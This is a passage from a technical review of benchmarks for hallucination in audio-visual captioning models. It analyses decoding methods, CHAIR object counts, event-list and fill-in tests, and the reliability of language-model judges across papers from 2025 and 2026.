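Later comparisons of these methods used questions with fixed answers, so they don't replicate the caption results, but they are an independent test of whether shifting attention in this way helps. Ra and colleagues adapted ASD to answer yes/no questions, using the official code and settings. On AVHBench, Qwen2.5-Omni improved from 80.3% to 84.0% on whether an object is visible and from 73.4% to 78.9% on whether it is making a sound. ASD is meant to reduce both kinds of error, and the second gain is large for a task with over 2,000 questions.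 But accuracy on whether sound and picture match fell from 74.9% to 70.1%, so the average over the three tasks rose by only 1.5 points.

On other benchmarks, ASD had little effect or lowered scores. The same model went from 60.5% to 60.1% on SVHalluc, the benchmark on speech and vision. On MUSIC-AVQA, a set of questions about musical performances, it fell from 64.5% to 62.4% and took 4.1 times as long to produce its first token. Jung and colleagues had said that ASD is for captioning and does not extend to general question answering, so these results don't contradict them.

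Jeong, Kim and Ro (2026), in *Modality-Shift Contrastive Decoding for Temporally Grounded Audio-Visual Understanding*, tested ASD on multiple-choice questions with another model, OmniVinci. Every score matched the unmodified model's to the decimal, probably because the method never switched on. It turns off when more than half of the attention goes to text, which may well happen when a question includes several written options. The researchers also looked only at the first token of each answer.

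AVCD's reported gains have also shrunk. The 2025 preprint reported relative improvements of 6% and 11% on AVHBench for two older models, but the published version's abstract gives 2% and 7%. When Ra and colleagues ran AVCD on Qwen2.5-Omni, the AVHBench average rose from 76.2% to 76.3%. A difference of one or two points between methods on the caption sets is therefore weak evidence that one method is better.

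### A count that cannot be right

Why the animal clips cause so many hallucinations is a separate question. Jung and colleagues blame unresolved disagreement between sound and picture, as in the clip of a braying zebra that led a model to report a dog. They support this with four counts for the animal set:

| What they counted | Clips |
|---|---|
| All clips | 363 |
| Sound and picture disagree | 272 |
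| Caption contains a hallucination | 175 |
| Hallucination with disagreement | 72 |

The figure of 175 exactly matches the C_S of unmodified Qwen2.5-Omni, so the counts presumably describe that model. Taken literally, they are impossible. If sound and picture disagree in 272 clips, they agree in only 91. But if only 72 of the 175 clips with hallucinations also had a disagreement, the other 103 would have to be among those 91. At least 84 clips must have had both a hallucination and a disagreement.

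The last row must therefore count something narrower than its label suggests. It may count captions in which the invented object is the one the model wrongly identified from one channel, as with the zebra and the dog. That would be a reasonable measure, but the paper doesn't define the row's count or explain how the researchers decided that sound and picture disagreed. The ICML page for the paper by Jung and colleagues shows no correction.

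Between 84 and 175 of the 175 hallucinations coincided with disagreement. That range isn't enough to conclude that most hallucinations happened without disagreement, as 72 out of 175 would imply if read literally, or that most happened with it. Depending on the overlap, the hallucination rate in the 91 agreeing clips could be anything from zero to 100%. Publishing that rate would settle whether disagreement goes together with hallucination.

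### Why the sets differ so much

Qwen2.5-Omni's C_S is 5.4 times as high on the animal set as on AudioSet, far more than sampling error could produce. Part of the gap comes from how many objects CHAIR recognizes in each caption. On AudioSet, C_I is higher than C_S, which is unusual and can happen only if captions contain very few recognized objects. If every faulty caption contains exactly one false mention, dividing C_S by C_I gives the average number of recognized mentions per caption, which is 1.3 for the animal set, 1.5 for VGGSound-All and 0.8 for AudioSet. Some faulty captions will contain two false mentions, which would raise all three figures, but the AudioSet captions would still have only about one recognized object each. Many probably have none, and CHAIR counts those as free of hallucination regardless of their content.

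The 5.4-fold gap in C_S is thus the product of a 3.4-fold gap in C_I and a 1.6-fold gap in the number of mentions. The 3.4-fold gap is expected because the animal set is meant to be hard, while the AudioSet clips passed a screening for clear sources that used Qwen2.5-Omni itself.

That screening also makes it risky to compare the two models. Qwen2.5-Omni has a clearly higher C_S than video-SALMONN-o1 on animals, and the two are level on VGGSound-All. Qwen2.5-Omni has the lower C_S only on the set it was used to help select, and the difference there is about 17 captions, which is within sampling error. For video-SALMONN-o1, which was not used in the selection, C_S differs 3.3-fold between animals and AudioSet.

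The ALOHa scores show no such gap. Unmodified Qwen2.5-Omni scores 40.7 on animals, 35.0 on VGGSound-All and 38.2 on AudioSet, so its animal captions are the best of the three on this metric. Anyone quoting a hallucination rate from this work therefore needs to name the test set and the metric as well as the model.

Comparisons between models on the same set are more informative when the differences are large. video-SALMONN2+, whose training includes explicit steps against hallucinated captions, has a C_S on average 43.9% lower than video-SALMONN-o1's across the three sets. Even the C_S of its three-billion-parameter version is 21.1% lower. A working test should show such a drop, but the paper gives no F1 for these models, so shorter captions may explain some of it.

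Comparing the two sizes of Qwen2.5-Omni avoids that problem. On VGGSound-All, the smaller model has a C_S of 40.52% and the larger one 30.70%, a difference of about 117 captions. The smaller model finds about as many of the listed objects as the larger one, with an implied recall of 48% against 47%, but names considerably more objects that are not on the list.

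## Event lists and model judges: captioning benchmarks of 2025 and 2026

CHAIR suits the one-sentence captions that Jung and colleagues tested, but many newer captioning models write several hundred words about a clip, describing who does what, in what order and with what sound. To check these longer captions, several groups have replaced the list of objects with a list of events, which are short statements such as "A diver swims near the whale shark." A language model judge then compares the caption with the list and reports which events are correct, missing or invented.

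### Missing and hallucinated events

*video-SALMONN 2* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced a captioning model and a test of this kind that later papers have reused. The test has 483 videos of 30 to 60 seconds. People described the picture and sound of each video in captions averaging 615 words. GPT-4o split these captions into single events, and people then refined the lists, which average 34.2 events per video.

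The judge, GPT-3.5, receives the list and the model's caption but not the video. It reports three kinds of error:

- missing events, which are on the list but not in the caption
- incorrect events, which are on the list but which the caption describes wrongly
- hallucinated events, which are in the caption but not on the list

The two rates are:

Miss = missing events / all events on the list

Hall = (incorrect events + hallucinated events) / all events on the list

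Tang and colleagues add the two to get a total error rate.

For the earlier clip of the man chopping carrots, an event list might contain four events: a man chops carrots, the knife hits the board, a cat sleeps near him, and a kettle whistles off camera. In the caption, the man chops carrots while a cat meows, a steaming kettle stands behind him, and a radio plays. A judge could mark the chopping as correct, the sound of the knife as missing, the cat and kettle as incorrect, and the radio as hallucinated. Miss would then be 25% and Hall 75%. Another judge might instead mark the kettle's whistle as missing and the standing kettle as hallucinated. Hall would stay at 75%, but Miss would rise to 50% and the total to 125%. Both judges would penalize the meow, but it would not be an error in an object count under the presence rule, because the cat is visible.

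The drawback is that events are less consistent units than objects. In a published list of 13 events about a whale shark, five describe the shark on screen, and two of them are nearly identical descriptions of a diver swimming near it. A model that mistook the shark for a whale could lose points on all five for misidentifying one animal.

Sounds other than speech also have little effect on the Miss rate. An average list has 6.1 events that involve sound, of which 4.6 are speech and 1.5 are other sounds. A model that left out every bark, siren and piece of music would raise its Miss rate by only about 4 points.

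### Low rates from short captions

The table gives some of the published results. The last column estimates how many of a caption's claims are wrong, assuming each claim corresponds to one event. The lower figure applies if every error adds an event that is not on the list, and the higher one if every error misdescribes a listed event.

| Model | Miss | Hall | Total | Estimated share of claims that are wrong |
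|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoLLaMA 2 | 56.8% | 8.9% | 65.7% | 17–21% |
| VideoLLaMA 3, picture only | 44.9% | 11.6% | 56.5% | 17–21% |
| video-SALMONN 2 | 10.0% | 12.9% | 22.9% | 13–14% |
| GPT-4o, picture only | 17.0% | 14.2% | 31.2% | 15–17% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 21.8% | 16.5% | 38.3% | 17–21% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 26.3% | 21.7% | 48.1% | 23–29% |

VideoLLaMA 2 has the lowest Hall score because its captions are short. Hall divides the number of errors by the number of events on the list, so a caption that contains few claims can't score badly. Hall is therefore not the share of the caption that is hallucinated. CHAIR's C_I divides by the number of objects the caption mentions, and a similar calculation here puts VideoLLaMA 2 behind video-SALMONN 2.

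GPT-4o had the second-lowest total error without receiving any audio. This fits the small weight of sound in the event lists and makes the test a weak measure of whether a model uses audio.

Tang and colleagues also used this kind of score to train video-SALMONN 2. The model wrote two captions for each training video, GPT-3.5 compared both with an event list, and training favoured the caption with the lower total error. The final model's total error is 22.9%, compared with 50.7% for the visual model they started from. Probably little of this gain comes from adapting to GPT-3.5 as a judge. When they used the much smaller Qwen3-4B as the judge in the first round of training and kept GPT-3.5 for the test, the total error after that round was 33.7%, the same as when GPT-3.5 judged both.

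The check against human opinion is less informative. People compared 180 pairs of captions from four models and chose the more complete and correct caption in each pair. The resulting ranking of the models matches the ranking by total error rate, but ranking them by Miss alone or Hall alone gives the same order, so the check can't show how well the judge finds hallucinations.

### More detail and more hallucination

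*Enhancing Multimodal LLM for Detailed and Accurate Video Captioning* (2024), which describes an earlier version of video-SALMONN 2, noted that longer texts have a higher hallucination rate. Ma, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Omni-Captioner*, examined this more closely using captions from Gemini 2.5 Pro. Longer captions covered a larger share of the details in the clips, but a larger share of the details they mentioned was wrong. This agrees with the image studies in which hallucinated objects cluster towards the end of a description.

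Ma and colleagues built Omni-Cloze, a fill-in-the-blank test with 2,320 clips averaging 34 seconds, to measure detail and hallucination together. An automated system writes a detailed description of each clip by questioning several models and comparing their answers. People correct the description, and a language model then replaces 30 of its details with blanks. Each blank comes with the right answer, three plausible wrong answers and the option "Not Given".

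The model under test writes an ordinary caption without seeing the blanks, and another language model fills them in from that caption alone. A wrong answer counts as a hallucination and "Not Given" as an omission. For the whistle in the carrot clip, the options might be a kettle, a train, a referee and a bird. A caption that reports a train whistle would be scored as a hallucination, while one that doesn't mention whistling would lead to "Not Given".

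| Captioning model | Correct | Not Given | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, as a share of blanks answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoLLaMA 2 | 6.6% | 92.0% | 1.4% | 18% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 16.6% | 80.9% | 2.5% | 13% |
| video-SALMONN 2 | 39.5% | 54.5% | 6.0% | 13% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.6% | 51.1% | 5.2% | 11% |
| Omni-Captioner | 56.4% | 33.2% | 10.4% | 16% |

Ma and colleagues trained Omni-Captioner from Qwen2.5-Omni, so these two models are the closest comparison. Correct details more than tripled after training, and hallucinated ones roughly quadrupled. The error rate per answered blank (last column, not from the paper) rose only a little, so most of the extra hallucination came from Omni-Captioner saying more.

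The same two models rank in the opposite order on the video-SALMONN 2 test. Omni-Captioner, the newer model, has a Hall of 10.9%, half of Qwen2.5-Omni's 21.7%. On the other test, it hallucinates four times as much as Qwen2.5-Omni.

Part of the explanation must be that Omni-Cloze only counts errors about details that have a blank. Qwen2.5-Omni's captions left four fifths of the blanks unanswered, and any false claims they contained about other details weren't counted. The choice of details probably also favours Omni-Captioner's coverage, since the same system wrote the test's descriptions and the model's training captions. Neither test shows which model invents more objects.

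### True details that the reference leaves out

Ma and colleagues acknowledge the gap in Omni-Cloze. They distinguish between describing a real detail wrongly and describing something unrelated to the clip. The "Not Given" option helps catch the first kind of error. They say the second kind is hard to measure reliably because a caption may mention something that is in the clip but missing from the reference.

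This problem of incomplete labels also arises with CHAIR, and longer references haven't removed it. If a caption of the carrot clip mentions a radio and the reference doesn't, Tang and colleagues count the radio as a hallucination, which penalizes the model even if a radio really was playing. Ma and colleagues have no blank for the radio, so they don't penalize an invented one.

The less harmful choice depends on how much the references leave out. Tang and colleagues describe their 615-word captions as complete but don't report how much a second annotator would have added. In AVHalluBench, which has shorter descriptions, about a third of the facts in one person's description had no support in another's. Longer references should leave out less, but a model that writes several hundred words will also mention more things that the annotator thought too minor to record.

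### Three benchmarks from 2026

Three captioning benchmarks have appeared since Jung and colleagues described the gap in May 2026: AVSCapBench and AVDC-test in July, and OmniCapBench in October. The table compares them with the two older tests.

| Benchmark | Clips | Source of the reference | What the score measures | Penalty for invented objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| video-SALMONN 2 test | 483 | people | missing, incorrect and unlisted events | yes, within an event rate |
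| Omni-Cloze | 2,320 | models, with human corrections | correct, wrong and omitted details | only if they replace a listed detail |
| AVSCapBench | 1,226 | people | share of events covered | no |
| AVDC-test | a sample from 10,000 videos | models, with a human check of the events | share of sound events missed | no |
| OmniCapBench | 786 | models, with human audits | matches between two structured lists | yes, but not in free captions |

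#### AVSCapBench

In *AVSCap*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had people describe clips of 30 to 120 seconds, one segment at a time. A second group checked the merged descriptions for omissions, hallucinations and sounds attached to the wrong thing. The set includes only videos with speech, sound effects and music. GPT-5 then split each description into visual events, audio events and "synergy" events, which link the two. For example, a marker's squeak is an audio event, and a hand drawing while the marker squeaks is a synergy event.

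Gemini 3.1 Pro decides whether a caption covers each event, and the score is the share covered. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | Visual | All audio | Sound effects only | Synergy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60.4% | 71.3% | 27.8% | 48.9% | 61.0% |
| AVSCap-7B | 59.3% | 64.3% | 30.8% | 57.7% | 60.4% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 41.9% | 39.2% | 8.7% | 16.2% | 35.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 34.8% | 13.7% | 7.2% | 7.0% | 21.5% |

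Gemini 3 Pro covers about 80% of the speech, which explains its high audio score. Even the best models mention fewer than a third of the sound effects, which include most barks, engines and whistles.

The scoring does not penalize invented objects. A model could add a dog, a radio and a passing train to every caption without losing a point, and might gain one if a guess happened to be right. None of the three rewards used in the final training stage of AVSCap-7B, a model from the same paper, penalizes false claims. Its high coverage is therefore little indication of how much it invents.

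One published example suggests why a penalty for events missing from the reference would be hard to add. The reference for a film clip with a helicopter ends as a man sprints across a rooftop. The captions from both Qwen2.5-Omni and AVSCap-7B continue with the man grabbing the helicopter, a crash, and a closing screen with the words "WATCH MORE" and "SUBSCRIBE". Two models are unlikely to invent the same closing screen, even though one was the starting point for the other, so the clip probably continues past the point where the reference ends. Unless the printed reference is only an excerpt, the penalty would count accurate descriptions of much of the clip as hallucinations.

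Wang and colleagues also tested whether models can describe one channel at a time, which would make the channel rule easier to apply. When they asked Gemini 3.1 Pro for the visual content of 100 clips without subtitles, 38% of its descriptions included something from the soundtrack. When they asked for the audio content, 48% included something from the picture. Telling the model not to mention the other channel lowered these figures to 23% and 11%. Asking for two separate captions would therefore not fully separate the claims about each channel.

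#### AVDC-test

*Empowering Long-form Omni-modal Understanding with Robust Audio Perception* (Yan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) introduces a sound-focused test that separates visible events from invisible ones, whose source is never in the picture. Each video has at least three kinds of environmental sound. About 37% of the sound events in the full dataset are invisible.

The table gives the share of events that captions missed.

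| Model | Visible sound events | Invisible sound events | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 26.7% | 46.7% | 34.8% |
| Yan and colleagues' model | 48.0% | 77.5% | 59.5% |
| video-SALMONN 2 | 60.6% | 87.3% | 70.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 60.5% | 90.7% | 72.1% |

All four do much worse when a sound's source is off screen. This supports the finding by Selvakumar and colleagues that models infer many sounds from the picture, and it does so using videos with their original soundtracks rather than swapped ones. Off-screen sounds may also be fainter, which could explain some of the gap.

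The test records the distinction the channel rule requires, but uses it only to measure omissions. If an ambulance siren sounds off screen and a caption says an ambulance drives past with its siren on, the caption gets credit for the siren, and its false claim about the picture does not affect the score.

The references are also less certain than human descriptions. Yan and colleagues built them from the output of several audio models. In a check on 300 samples, the two general-purpose models had F1 scores of only 0.47 and 0.45 for sound events and rarely agreed. Merging their answers, adding information from the picture and having Gemini 2.5 Flash verify the result twice raised F1 to 0.89. For the test itself, GPT-4o extracted the events from the finished captions and people verified them, but events that the captions had left out could easily stay missing. Such gaps matter little if a score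 counts only omissions, but they are a serious problem if it counts inventions, because a real event missing from the reference could be counted as invented.

#### OmniCapBench

*OmniCapBench* comes closest to penalizing invented objects separately. The model being tested fills in a structured file instead of writing a caption. The file has three lists, one of the people, objects and scenes in the video, one of the camera shots, and one of the sounds and lines of dialogue. Entries have identifiers and links, and shots and sounds also have start and end times. A program checks that the links and times are valid and pairs shots and sounds with the reference by their overlap in time. A language model helps pair the people, objects and scenes, and a judge then compares the descriptions within each pair.

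The benchmark scores these descriptions on recall, which is how much of the reference the model's entry covers, and precision, which is how much of the model's entry the reference supports. Gemini 3.1 Pro has a recall of 43.8% and a precision of 67.1% for people and objects. The precision score covers only entries that have a match in the reference, so it doesn't mean that a third of the model's objects are invented. An invented object, such as an imaginary radio, would have no match and would instead lower the F1 score for finding people and objects, which also falls when a model misses something real.

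The table shows F1 scores for finding each kind of entry and, in the last column, for linking a sound to the right shot.

| Model | People and objects | Shots | Sounds and dialogue | Sound linked to shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.6% | 76.2% | 63.3% | 51.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.7% | 70.9% | 58.5% | 43.7% |
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus | 73.6% | 71.3% | 53.9% | 40.2% |
| Seed2.0 | 65.3% | 72.6% | 4.5% | 3.5% |
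| Qwen3-Omni-Instruct | 54.8% | 50.0% | 41.7% | 13.3% |

A model's skill at describing visuals is evidently a poor predictor of its skill at describing sound. Seed2.0 ranks second to Gemini 3.1 Pro on shots but lists almost no sounds, a gap that a single score for the whole caption would hide.

The paper also reports that "audio hallucination" makes up 17.9% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's failures. This percentage is not a count of invented sounds but one score's shortfall from 100%, divided by the sum of the shortfalls of all the scores. The published percentages fit if the score used for "audio hallucination" is the F1 score for sounds, which also falls when the model misses sounds or times them badly.

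Incomplete references affect this benchmark as well. In a video about a leaf blower, the reference describes the operator's shirt, jeans and boots. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro both add work gloves with orange accents. The gloves are probably real, but the reference doesn't mention them, and both descriptions received only 3 for precision. The benchmark's lists of people, objects and scenes are meant to cover only key entities that a viewer could follow through the video. They average 7.4 entries for videos with an average of 14.5 shots, so they can't include most of what is visible. Using them as a ground-truth object set would mislabel many correct background details as hallucinations.

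Of the 6,537 sound entries, 5,370 are dialogue. Other sounds average about 1.5 per video, which makes them as scarce as in the video-SALMONN 2 test.

The main comparison also leaves out ASID-Captioner and AVoCaDO because they follow the structured format too poorly, even though both were made specifically for captioning video with sound.

### Model judges compared with object counts

A judge's main advantage is that it has no fixed vocabulary. With a good event list, it can check the kettle, the radio and the meow, which CHAIR with MS-COCO's categories would miss. The list also lets it check whether the whistle came before or after the man picked up the knife. In principle, it could apply the channel rule without a separate program to sort phrases into sight and sound.

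Model judges make scores harder to reproduce. Yan and colleagues reran the video-SALMONN 2 test with GPT-3.5 as the judge, following what they describe as the original procedure.

| Model | Miss, original | Miss, rerun | Hall, original | Hall, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| video-SALMONN 2 | 10.0% | 21.2% | 12.9% | 17.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 26.3% | 41.7% | 21.7% | 15.4% |

Shorter captions the second time would explain why Qwen2.5-Omni had more omissions and fewer hallucinations, but not why video-SALMONN 2 got worse on both. The cause could be a different version of the model, a different prompt or a change in GPT-3.5. The discrepancy is large enough to change the paper's conclusion. Yan and colleagues' own model has a total error of 37.6%, slightly lower than the 38.8% they measured for video-SALMONN 2 but much higher than the 22.9% that Tang and colleagues published.

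Changing the judge can affect scores even more. *OmniCapBench* scored identical outputs with three judges of increasing strength (Qwen3.6-27B, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro). When the judge rated a whole caption at once, the score rose from 71.2 to 83.1 and then 93.9. Scores varied by 7.7 points on a fill-in test like Omni-Cloze and by only 1.4 points with the paper's own method. Giving the judge a smaller task evidently makes scores depend less on the choice of judge, though the researchers had an interest in showing this.

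Judges are also more dependable at some tasks than others. On 200 AVSCapBench videos, Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with people on 97% of the visual events, 95% of the audio events and 91% of the synergy events. These rates are high, though not corrected for chance, but they only cover deciding whether a caption mentions one given event. Finding hallucinations is harder because a judge has to pick out every claim in a long caption and check whether anything on the event list supports it. Tang and colleagues report no comparable agreement figure for hallucinated events.

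CHAIR gives the same result every time for the same captions, labels and word lists, and it costs almost nothing to run. Its mistakes are easy to trace: if it counts the color "orange" as a fruit, anyone can find the line in the synonym list and correct it. Correcting a model judge usually means changing its instructions and scoring everything again. An object rate is also easier to interpret than an event rate, because it doesn't depend on how finely GPT-4o or GPT-5 divided the reference into events.

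### Whether the gap remains

None of the three benchmarks published since May 2026 provides a standard test for object hallucination in audio-visual captioning. AVSCapBench and AVDC-test don't penalize invented objects, and OmniCapBench penalizes them only in structured lists. Both Ra and colleagues and Jeong and colleagues later tested Jung and colleagues' method using questions with fixed answers, so their tests did not establish the repurposed caption sets as a standard either.

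The video-SALMONN 2 test, from 2025, is the strongest of the five candidates for a standard benchmark. It penalizes false claims in free captions of video with sound, and papers do reuse it. But its Hall rate combines invented objects with wrong actions, misquoted speech and misread on-screen text, so a Hall rate of 13% doesn't show how often a model invents objects.
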